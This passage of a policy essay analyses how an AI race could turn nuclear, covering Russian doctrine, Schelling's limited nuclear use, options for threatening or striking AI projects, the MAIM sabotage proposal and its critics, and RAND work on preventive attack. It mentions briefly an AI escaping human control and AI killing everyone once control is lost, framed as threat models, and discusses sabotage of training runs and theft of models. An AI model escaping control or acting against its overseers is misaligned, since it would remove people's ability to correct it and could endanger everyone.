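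Russian officials can also stretch the doctrine's existing wording. In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that the doctrine in effect permits a "preventive" nuclear strike. Рутковская (2026), in *Медведев назвал условие для упреждающего ядерного удара*, quotes him as tying such a strike to a mass non-nuclear air attack that could cause industrial, ecological or social disasters. The decree lists such disasters as risks, not as conditions for nuclear use. Medvedev treated a risk as a condition for use, and a Russian government that added AI to the list of risks could later do the same with AI.

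Even Medvedev's version starts with a mass attack, so it does not cover striking a rival before it becomes stronger. He also wrote that Ukraine and the West had already created situations in which the doctrine allowed nuclear use, but that Russia had seen no "direct need" for it. According to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War regards his threats as part of a campaign to frighten Western governments. Ukraine has sent large numbers of drones and missiles into Russia for years, which on a plain reading satisfies the condition on mass air attack. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response, so the doctrine's permission is clearly not enough to make it do so.

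It is harder to know whether a doctrine's lack of permission would stop a leader from using nuclear weapons. Podvig is persuasive about 2022, but he cannot separate the doctrine's effect from the effects of American warnings, Chinese and Indian disapproval, and Putin's ability to withdraw from Kherson. His argument also depends on Russia having had only a weak claim that it faced an existential threat. A state about to face a superintelligent rival might have a much stronger claim, and it could not end the danger by withdrawing troops. Other governments afraid of the same rival might accept that claim even though no attack had occurred.

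Published doctrine is therefore likely to restrain leaders most when they have time and still care about foreign opinion, and least in a sudden crisis that they expect to end their state. Trump, Xi and Putin, who might face such a crisis, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a timetable, and that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

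If Russia or China publicly added a rival's AI to the risks or triggers listed in its nuclear doctrine, the leading state would know that the project had become a nuclear matter and might have weeks or months to negotiate. As of early December 2026, neither had done so. This is mildly reassuring, but before 2020 Russia had published only a general statement of its conditions for nuclear use, and a government that had decided to treat superintelligence as an attack might not announce it until the crisis had begun.

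## Limited nuclear use to stop a rival's AI project

A government that saw no sense in general nuclear war might still explode one or two weapons to frighten its rival into a concession. Strategists call this limited nuclear use. It could tempt a state falling behind in AI because it seems to offer a middle course between accepting the rival's lead for good and destroying both countries.

### Schelling's theory

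The economist Thomas Schelling put the idea of limited nuclear use to President Kennedy in July 1961, in a memo about West Berlin. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and Western troops could not have held it against the much larger Soviet-led forces around it. A threat to answer a local defeat with all-out nuclear war was hard to believe, and Schelling saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win the local battle. His alternative, quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin 2026), was to fire a few weapons to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy". The explosions were meant to convince Soviet leaders that going on was too dangerous, and the damage they did hardly mattered.

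Neither side fully controls what happens after a nuclear explosion. Forces go on alert, officers have minutes to interpret what they see, and someone may start a general war that neither government wants. Schelling called using this risk to coerce a rival a "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose general war can still credibly threaten to make it more likely, and the side less willing to accept that risk has to give way.

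Schelling also coined the word "compellence" for making an opponent change what it is doing, as opposed to deterring it from starting. Making a rival stop an AI project that is already running would be compellence. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, because the opponent has to back down visibly and believe that a second demand won't follow.

The values from the earlier calculation (1 for independence, 0 for subjugation, −2 for general war) help to show who should give way. Suppose a state that holds out gets an outcome worth 1 unless general war breaks out, which has probability r. If backing down is worth v, the state should hold out when

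(1 − r) − 2r > v

which rearranges to r < (1 − v) / 3.

A lagging state that sees a 60 percent chance of subjugation if it backs down has v = 0.4, so it should accept up to a 20 percent risk of war. A leading state that would lose little by pausing its project might have v = 0.9 and should give way once the risk passes about 3 percent. These numbers are made up, but they show why the theory appeals to a desperate state.

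The result reverses if the leading state expects its rival to overtake and dominate it during the pause. Its leaders might then put v at 0.3 and accept a risk of 23 percent, and the lagging state would have exploded a nuclear weapon without stopping the project. A demand that both sides stop is therefore much more likely to work than a demand that only the leading state stop.

Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official during the Berlin crisis, thought Schelling's plan was a "mug's game". He told an interviewer in 1983 that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first side twelve, until somebody decided that the point was to strike first with everything. Leaders could run a large total risk of general war without ever choosing to. If each exchange carried a 10 percent chance of general war, three would carry a 27 percent chance, more than even the determined leading state described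 above should accept. But its leaders would face the risk 10 percent at a time, and they might accept it each time in the hope that the other side was about to give up.

Gavin adds that the Soviets might have mistaken a demonstration for the start of a general attack. A president who foresaw this would have had reason to use many weapons at once or, more probably, none.

The closest thing to a test of the theory was the Johnson administration's graduated conventional bombing of North Vietnam, which Gavin traces partly to Schelling's ideas. The bombing was meant to make the North stop supporting the insurgency in the South, and it failed. One nuclear weapon would be far more frightening, but North Vietnam's leaders showed how much punishment a government will accept when it considers the demand intolerable.

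### Plans for a warning shot

In October 1961 Kennedy approved a version of the idea in a plan for Berlin. Its nuclear stage could begin with a few attacks meant mainly to show that the West was willing to use nuclear weapons. NATO's 1969 guidelines on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons also included a demonstrative shot. In November 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told a Senate committee that NATO had a contingency plan for one. The next day Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said he knew of no such plan. Given that disagreement, a Soviet officer could hardly have been sure of recognizing such a shot as a signal.

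French presidents have reserved the right to give an aggressor one nuclear warning, which they would not repeat. If the aggressor kept going, France would launch its full strike next. This partly answers Nitze, because France announces in advance that it won't trade three weapons for six. But if the warning failed, the president would have to give in or start a war that would destroy France. A state lagging in AI that copied this policy would face the same choice, perhaps within days.

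American officials have long attributed a similar idea to Russia, called "escalate to de-escalate", in which Russia would use a nuclear weapon to end a conventional war on its own terms. Three Russian military writers proposed something similar in 1999, and Russia's published policy refers to ending conflicts on acceptable conditions. However, the phrase does not appear in Russia's published doctrine, and many specialists think that Americans mistook one position in a military debate for settled policy. Russia did not try it in 2022, when its army was retreating in Ukraine, although it has the weapons to do so. *Trump's nuclear review* (Creedon, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) puts Russia's short- and medium-range nuclear systems at about 2,000, reportedly ten times the American number.

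All three versions were designed for a war that had already begun, but a state that used a nuclear weapon against an AI project would be starting one. NATO's planners could also choose a target outside the Soviet Union, whereas the main AI projects are inside the United States and China. To hit one, the lagging state would probably have to fire a long-range weapon at the homeland of a nuclear power, whose warning system is designed to detect such an attack.

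### The Pentagon's search for smaller options

The United States is looking for more ways to use a small number of nuclear weapons. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, who is leading the Pentagon's review of nuclear strategy, said he worried more about a regional war turning nuclear than about a mass attack on the United States, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). The Pentagon does not plan to publish the review, but Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, expects it to lead to more types of smaller, shorter-range nuclear weapons. The United States already has two, a bomb and a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and the Navy plans to add a nuclear cruise missile by 2032.

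The worry behind the review is that a rival could use Schelling's strategy against the United States. If a rival used one small nuclear weapon, a president with only large ones might have to choose between doing nothing and destroying a country. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, argues that a wider range of weapons would make rivals less likely to attempt such a strike. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) replies that nobody can guarantee that even the smallest nuclear use would stay limited.

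Both may be right. If the president can answer a nuclear demonstration in kind, a lagging state has less to gain from one, but the president may also find it easier to escalate.

There is a little evidence that escalation could stop short of general war. The Heritage Foundation (2026) ran a tabletop exercise about Taiwan, followed by AI simulations, and concluded that regional nuclear use would not automatically become an all-out exchange, although the limits on escalation were fragile. The simulations used a single language model trained on data from the exercise, so they are not independent confirmation of its findings.

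The review may also affect how safe China feels. NBC News reported that the review would put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. Colby said that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Chinese leaders who believed that American policy rested on this view would have less reason to fear an American AI breakthrough. But they might be less reassured by a 2022 report, co-written by Colby, that recommended plans for limited nuclear strikes on China's defence industry during a war.

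### Four ways to threaten an AI project

Little has been written about nuclear use against AI projects, and no published study appears to be devoted to it. Colby's 2022 recommendation is the closest proposal to a nuclear strike on an AI facility, although it concerns a war with China, not a race for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues discuss states risking nuclear war to stop a rival's AI, but do not examine how those states might use a nuclear weapon. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wanted countries to be willing to launch conventional airstrikes on data centers that violated an international ban, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. The 2025 proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also relies on non-nuclear measures, including sabotage and physical strikes.

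The most detailed treatment of a nuclear option is Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which concerns an AI that has escaped human control rather than a rival state's project. Vermeer asks whether the United States could stop such an AI by exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics. His strategic conclusions also apply to a race between states. The table compares this option with three others a lagging state might consider.

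| Form | Could it delay the project? | Would it look limited? | Likely reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit threat | Only if the rival chooses to slow down | Yes, unless forces move too | Counter-threats, higher alert, more secrecy |
| Test or remote detonation | Only if the rival chooses to slow down | Probably, if announced first | Sanctions, higher alert, perhaps a test in return |
| High-altitude burst | Possibly, but nobody can predict by how much | Probably not | Possibly a large nuclear strike |
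| Strike on a facility | Probably by weeks or months | Perhaps, if there is only one | Military retaliation, quite possibly nuclear |

A threat is the least drastic of these options, and Soviet hints of a nuclear attack brought China to border talks in 1969. But China only had to agree to meet. A leading state would have to give up something it was close to obtaining, and it would wonder whether the lagging state would risk its own destruction to stop a training run. To make the threat credible, the lagging state might move missiles or load bombers, which the leading state could mistake for preparation to attack. The Soviet Union reportedly made that mistake about Israel's missile display in 1973.

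A test on the lagging state's own territory, or an explosion over empty ocean, would show more resolve without killing people directly. American officials considered a demonstration before they bombed Hiroshima, but a panel of scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer told them it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. A demonstration then would at least have shown Japan's leaders that the atomic bomb worked. Everyone now knows that nuclear weapons work, so a demonstration today would prove only that a government was willing to break the taboo on using them. It might even suggest weakness, because the government would have chosen the least dangerous explosion available.

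A state might consider a high-altitude nuclear burst against a rival whose computing is spread over many sites, because the burst's effects cover a wide area. In 1962 an American test far above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii. Vermeer considers the effect on modern electronics highly uncertain and thinks the only way to settle the question would be to set off such a weapon. Large computing facilities may be well shielded, while the power grid that hospitals and water systems depend on may not be, so the attacker could cause a national disaster and leave the AI project mostly intact.

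Vermeer warns that, without prior communication, such a burst would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. An attacker planning to destroy a country's missiles might well begin by disrupting its communications and sensors. In the earlier example of a false alarm, a radar that detected nothing was strong evidence against an attack. The same reading would no longer be reassuring if a nuclear explosion might have disabled the radar.

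The United States and the Soviet Union both carried out high-altitude nuclear tests during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and neither treated the other's as an attack. But each exploded its weapons over its own test areas, as part of a series the other side knew about. A burst over the rival's territory would have neither safeguard.

A strike on an AI facility would be the option most clearly connected to the lagging state's complaint. It would also kill people, and it would spread radioactive fallout if the explosion was close to the ground. A warning system might detect just one missile. Stanislav Petrov reasoned in 1983 that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles, which suggests that officers might wait before assuming a full-scale attack. After the explosion, the target country's leader would have to respond to a nuclear attack on the country's soil. Doing nothing would invite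 another attack, and the obvious response in kind would be a strike on the attacker's AI facilities.

An attacker can destroy a data center without a nuclear weapon. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on privately owned data centers. Conventional missiles would have more difficulty reaching a well-defended site in the United States or China, but using a nuclear warhead instead would mostly add fear.

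### Why the project would probably continue

One strike might delay a project only briefly. Suppose the project's computing doubles every year and is spread equally over ten sites, and the project still adds all the new computing it had planned after an attack. If the attacker destroys a fraction s of the computing, the project needs log₂(1 + s) years to return to its level before the attack, or about 50 days if it loses one site.

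| Sites destroyed, out of ten | Time to regain the lost computing |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 weeks |
| 5 | 7 months |
| 9 | 11 months |

These figures are illustrative. The American lead over China is roughly four to nine months, so destroying one site would probably not erase it. Destroying five sites might, but no president would regard five nuclear explosions on American soil as a limited signal.

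The real delay could be longer if the attack killed leading researchers, or if investors withdrew and engineers left. It could be shorter if the government took over computing power that companies had been using to serve customers and gave it to the project. The victim would keep what its researchers had learned, and probably its best models, because copying a model to another site is easy compared with rebuilding a data center.

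The attack might also bring about the threat it was meant to prevent, because it would give the leading state a powerful reason to hurry. Any officials who had doubted that they needed superintelligence, or worried about building it unsafely, might now see the ability to disarm their attacker as their surest protection, though this was the capability the attacker had feared. They could move the work to protected sites, hide it, and skip safety tests that took too long.

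### Using the explosion to force a negotiation

A defender of limited use could accept all of this and reply that the lagging state never expected to destroy the project, just as Schelling did not propose using nuclear weapons to win a battle for Berlin. The strike would aim to convince the leading state's government that continuing was more dangerous than stopping, while the lagging state still had a deterrent to bargain with. Other countries, terrified by the first hostile nuclear explosion since 1945, would press both sides to negotiate. If offered a pause that applied to everyone, the leading state might well prefer it to a growing risk of war.

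This argument is stronger than the one about delay. Kennedy had far more nuclear weapons than Khrushchev, yet he gave up missiles in Turkey rather than attack Cuba. A president might be equally unwilling to risk a city for an AI system whose benefits were still uncertain.

However, agreeing on what to stop would be much harder than it was during the Cuban missile crisis. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, which applies Cold War ideas about limited nuclear war to superintelligence, questions whether great powers can identify the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. The lagging state might demand a halt too early, when its fears seemed absurd, or too late, after the decisive work was finished. Inspectors would need months to set up reliable checks on AI research, but two governments on high alert after a nuclear explosion might have only hours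 or days.

The leading state would also have to consider later demands. If one nuclear explosion had stopped its most important project, its rival might use another to get its way over Taiwan or trade, and other nuclear-armed states would have learned that this kind of coercion works. The leading state could therefore refuse even a reasonable pause simply because its rival had used a nuclear weapon to demand it.

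An explicit threat, or perhaps an announced test, could convey the same demand with less danger and would leave both governments more time to discuss it. A high-altitude burst would be the worst option for negotiation because it could cut the communications the two leaders would need.

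## The proposal to deter AI dominance by sabotage, and its nuclear risk

A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI project would probably try hacking and sabotage long before it considered using a nuclear weapon. The best-known plan based on such sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They hope the threat of sabotage by rivals will deter states from racing to superintelligence. Several critics think such threats could lead to nuclear war.

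### Why a rival's project threatens survival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state's bid for superintelligence endangers other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the state keeps control of its AI, it may be able to dominate all the others. If it loses control, the AI may kill everyone, however good the state's intentions were. China's first bomb did not pose this second danger, so a state lagging in AI could have a reason to act against its rival that American officials lacked in 1964.

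The three authors expect such a state to respond in steps, starting with the least provocative:

1. Espionage against the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks that delete code or damage data centers and the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centers or power plants.
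5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centers and threats to things unrelated to AI.

The sabotage proposal describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary. Its escalation ladder does not include nuclear weapons, but the last step has no upper limit. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts nuclear strikes and high-altitude nuclear bursts at the top of a similar list.

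*Superintelligence Strategy* also charts what might follow if the US government started a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The chart branches according to whether China sabotages the project, which country pulls ahead, whether the leader keeps control of its AI, and whether it builds a superweapon. Every branch ends in escalation, in one country crushing the other, or in "omnicide", the death of everyone. In one example, the American project outpaces China's and stays under control but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, and China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The chart gives no probabilities and does not separate nuclear escalation from other kinds. In the chart, human extinction results from losing control of the AI, not from nuclear war.

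Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would operate alongside nuclear deterrence, so any fight over data centers would be between states that already had nuclear missiles aimed at each other.

### How a fight over data centers could turn nuclear

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of escalation: deliberate; inadvertent, when a state crosses a rival's threshold without meaning to; and accidental, which includes unauthorized acts. The proposal's escalation ladder is a plan for deliberate escalation, but most of its nuclear danger comes from the other two kinds.

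The attacks would be dangerous partly because they would hit the homeland of a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that a missile strike on a data center would be worse. A large project might also have too many sites to hit with conventional weapons. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

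Even a few long-range missiles with ordinary explosives would trigger the same satellite warnings as a nuclear attack, and nobody could be sure what they carried until they landed. A president could wait if he or she trusted the country's missile submarines to survive, but might not after suspecting that the attacker had located them. China would be in a worse position if it were the target instead, because it has fewer missile submarines and is learning to launch on warning.

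Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But American missile silos are also in remote parts of states such as Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. A missile aimed at a data center there could look like the start of an attack on the silos.

Cyberattacks on power and networks can cause a similar misunderstanding, because a military base may share a power grid and data cables with a data center. Command posts have their own generators, but officers who lost outside power and several data links within an hour would still want to know why. They could call repair crews and investigate if they had no fear for their nuclear forces, but if they believed that a rival's AI might be able to disable their command system, they could take the failures for the start of an attempt to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025),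 in *Against racing to AGI*, expect nuclear powers in this position to move closer to hair-trigger alert and to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

The saboteur's own precautions could increase the nuclear risk. A lagging state that feared losing its deterrent would expect retaliation for wrecking a data center, so it might send out its missile trucks and submarines before it acted. The leading state would then see an attack on its territory and a rival's nuclear forces dispersing on the same day. If the lagging state trusted its deterrent, it could leave its missiles where they were, and the leading state could much more easily recognise the attack as sabotage.

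### What happens when sabotage only delays

Sabotage would probably have to happen many times, because a developer can repair most damage. Suppose a state wants to hold its rival back for T years, each attack causes a delay of d years, and each carries an independent chance e of general nuclear war. The total chance of war is then

1 − (1 − e)^(T/d)

The table applies this to a five-year delay, with made-up values of e.

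| Chance of general war per attack | 20 attacks, each causing a three-month delay | 5 attacks, each causing a one-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 64% | 23% |

A risk of 0.1 percent per attack might be plausible if neither side feared for its nuclear deterrent. If that fear raised the risk to even 1 percent, a long campaign of minor sabotage would become about as dangerous as one very reckless act. The risk of each attack would also depend on the attacks before it. It might fall if the two governments got used to sabotage, as they have to espionage, or it might rise if the victim lost patience after repeated attacks.

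The lagging state could also run out of ways to delay its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a leading project might use its own AI systems to fix security flaws until hackers could no longer get in, which would leave only missile threats. They imagine a state firing at a data center because it wrongly believes there is a secret training run inside.

If its sabotage failed, a lagging state could tolerate its rival's economic and technical lead as long as its own deterrent was secure, but if it expected to lose that deterrent, it would be under pressure to make graver threats while it still could. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge a version of this problem in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

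### The link to Taiwan

The West gets nearly all its advanced AI chips from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say many analysts see at least a one-in-ten chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade. An invasion would harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and they think it could give China a decisive lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes destroying chip supply chains among the most extreme forms of sabotage.

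China could therefore blockade Taiwan to slow American AI without attacking American soil. A blockade would be less provocative than a missile strike on Texas, but it could still lead to war. The United States has deliberately left open whether it would fight for Taiwan, and both countries have spent decades planning for that war.

Cutting off new chips would not affect those already in American data centers. If a project had planned to double its computing power every year, it would have about 71 percent of the planned amount after six months without deliveries and half after a year. A blockade would therefore work best several years before superintelligence, when Chinese leaders would have the least evidence that it was needed. It would do little against an intelligence explosion running on existing chips.

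The dispute over Taiwan has been unresolved since 1949, and China can keep waiting as long as its nuclear weapons make the United States cautious about intervening. If Chinese leaders thought American AI would soon make those weapons useless, they might invade while the weapons still deterred intervention. A war that began over Taiwan for other reasons could also spread to AI projects. Delaney notes that attacks on data centers in the United States would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting.

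### Whether the threat makes war more likely

In the RAND Corporation paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made an early case against MAIM, which Mazarr has since restated. The argument is that under MAIM, each side would threaten to start a war over conditions that nobody could define, while studying the other's research with near-paranoid intensity. The three warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat might not slow anyone down, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to prevent the attack, and so would have a reason to hurry.

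Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. States will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone recommends it, and poor intelligence could cause a premature attack in any case. MAIM would add agreed steps, regular talks and inspections to a confrontation that would otherwise have none. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, and say that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence is the aggressive act.

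Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger would exist without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say they cannot determine whether a race or mutual sabotage carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation. But the reply about aggression has a drawback that Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss. Most published nuclear doctrines give no grounds for using nuclear weapons against a training run, because a training run is not an attack. If governments came to regard a bid for superintelligence as an act of war, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, a lagging state would find it easier to justify both sabotage and nuclear threats.

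Mazarr also objects that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists similar campaigns against Nazi Germany, which also had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea, which had already tested a bomb before the reported American cyber operations against it. North Korea is the most useful precedent of the three, but its arsenal was tiny, and sabotage did not stop it from growing.

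Mazarr and Mueller now both favour making AI systems resilient to attack. Mazarr takes this position in the same essay, and Mueller takes it in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

### Unclear red lines and unreliable evidence

Hendrycks proposes one main red line, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that this line is too late and too hard to detect. AI already helps researchers, and its share of the work grows gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a project crosses the line. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign governments have even less information.

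Inspections would help, but Abecassis thinks the argument for them is circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet it cannot tell when to carry out the threat until it has inspections. The state might avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but it would then be starting near the top of the escalation ladder. Abecassis would rather set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, where outsiders could see a violation.

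Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts, an intelligence explosion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. They say American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no state has taken down the American power grid.

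This example shows that vague threats can work, but it also poses a problem for MAIM, because the third step of its ladder includes cyberattacks on power plants that supply data centers. A lagging state that took this step would be testing the same vague nuclear threat that Hendrycks and Khoja credit with protecting the grid.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. Governments can count chips and photograph data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more, and satellites can detect little sign of it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that it had built cheaply. Arnold also imagines a false alarm, in which China stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and the United States attacks because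 it mistakes this for a superintelligence project. If each side expects the other to make such mistakes, each has a reason to strike first.

A government that suspected a breakthrough would usually have days or weeks to check, much longer than Petrov had in 1983. But Petrov could compare the satellite's report with ground radar, and there is no equally independent check on a report about a secret model. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they again attribute the problem to advanced AI in general rather than to MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM, but it doesn't help a president decide how to respond to an uncertain report.

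### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be reliable enough to deter a determined state. Companies can rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Abecassis adds that developers watch training closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

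Defenders of MAIM argued in replies below Wildeford and Delaney's article that the largest projects still need huge, concentrated computing sites, which a major power can find and cripple. Hendrycks and Khoja add that these sites are hard to bury because they use so much power and produce so much heat, and that security at most laboratories is lax. The defenders also count theft as a form of sabotage, since stealing a model narrows the gap between the two states.

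Theft is probably the safest option on the ladder, because it destroys nothing and can make a lagging state less afraid. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to have the very best cybersecurity, because states that can spy and sabotage quietly have less need for missiles. The companies would be hard to persuade. A stolen model would also help China less than it seems, because China has far fewer chips to run it on.

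Delaney also gives rough odds for the confrontation: a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally; if so, a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months; and, after such attacks, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works roughly as its authors predict, and about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney does not estimate how likely that second outcome is to turn nuclear. The odds are one researcher's judgement, but they show how close success is to disaster under MAIM, since the two differ only in how Washington responds to the final demand.

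### Whether fear of nuclear war would keep sabotage small

Nuclear weapons could also make the confrontation safer. Fear of nuclear war might lead both governments to limit themselves to hacking and bribery and avoid military strikes. In Abecassis's experience of tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars and expects fear of escalation to hold China back.

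The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the classic account of a related idea, the stability–instability paradox. When neither side can win a nuclear war, both may feel free to fight at lower levels, because they expect the fear of nuclear war to limit the fighting. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* argues that this limit is an illusion and that low-level military aggression between nuclear powers raises the risk that a nuclear weapon will go off unintentionally.

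For most of an AI race, the optimists are probably right. Great powers already hack each other routinely, and leaders who can choose between an anonymous cyberattack and a missile will nearly always choose the cyberattack. But players in an exercise don't have to worry about whether their real submarines are safe. The theory also assumes that neither side can win a nuclear war, and a lagging state would begin to doubt this as its rival approached superintelligence.

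In Abecassis's exercises, small sabotage slowed both projects but stopped neither, and Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes halted AI development. A lagging state could accept a delay if it only wanted to avoid falling further behind. But if it believed that sabotage had merely delayed its rival's superintelligence by a year, its leaders would have to decide during that year whether to accept the outcome, negotiate, or try something more dangerous.

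## What studies and games say about preventive attack and nuclear war

Political scientists have long studied why states attack rivals before those rivals grow stronger, and a few have now applied that work to AI. The main attempt is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND. They conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but they also identify beliefs that would make one more likely. Many supporters of an AI race already hold those beliefs.

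### What leaders would weigh

A state is most likely to attack, on this account, when it expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival and thinks force is a cost-effective way to prevent that. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables:

1. The characteristics of the expected shift in power.
2. How well the available kinds of preventive action would work.
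3. What they would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A lagging state has time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the rival's economy and armed forces, but it may not if AI systems start improving themselves and change the military balance within months. Burdette and Demelash think the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

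An attack is more tempting if the rival's project depends on a few huge data centers. The RAND study therefore recommends spreading computing over many well-protected sites, with spare capacity. But if Mazarr is right that only nuclear weapons could hit hundreds of sites, dispersal could defeat a conventional attack and leave a nuclear one as the only kind with much chance of success. Most leaders would then give up the idea of attacking, but any who didn't would be considering a far more destructive attack.

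The main risk of attacking a nuclear power is nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might still attack if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and believed they could use force without causing a general war.

The fourth variable covers blackmail by a stronger rival as well as war. Britain and France have lived with a far stronger United States for 80 years without considering an attack on it, because they don't expect it to conquer them. China has less reason to feel safe, and the dispute over Taiwan gives Beijing and Washington a reason to expect conflict whatever happens in AI.

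A deliberate attack becomes likely only if all four variables favour it, which helps explain why the overall judgement is reassuring. Uncertainty about AGI complicates that judgement. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation, suggests that this uncertainty could strengthen the pressure to attack or make leaders hesitate. The effect probably depends largely on whether the opportunity to attack will last, because leaders who could attack just as easily next year have a good reason to wait for better evidence that leaders who think their last chance is about to pass do not have.

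### Attacking to keep a monopoly

The RAND study, later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that a state seems more likely to attack when it is in the lead and wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from getting one.

This is plausible because a government that already has AGI doesn't have to be persuaded that AGI is possible, and its own AI systems could help it find and disrupt the rival's project. It might also expect those systems to weaken any retaliation. But it has less to lose by waiting, because a rival that catches up does not automatically conquer it.

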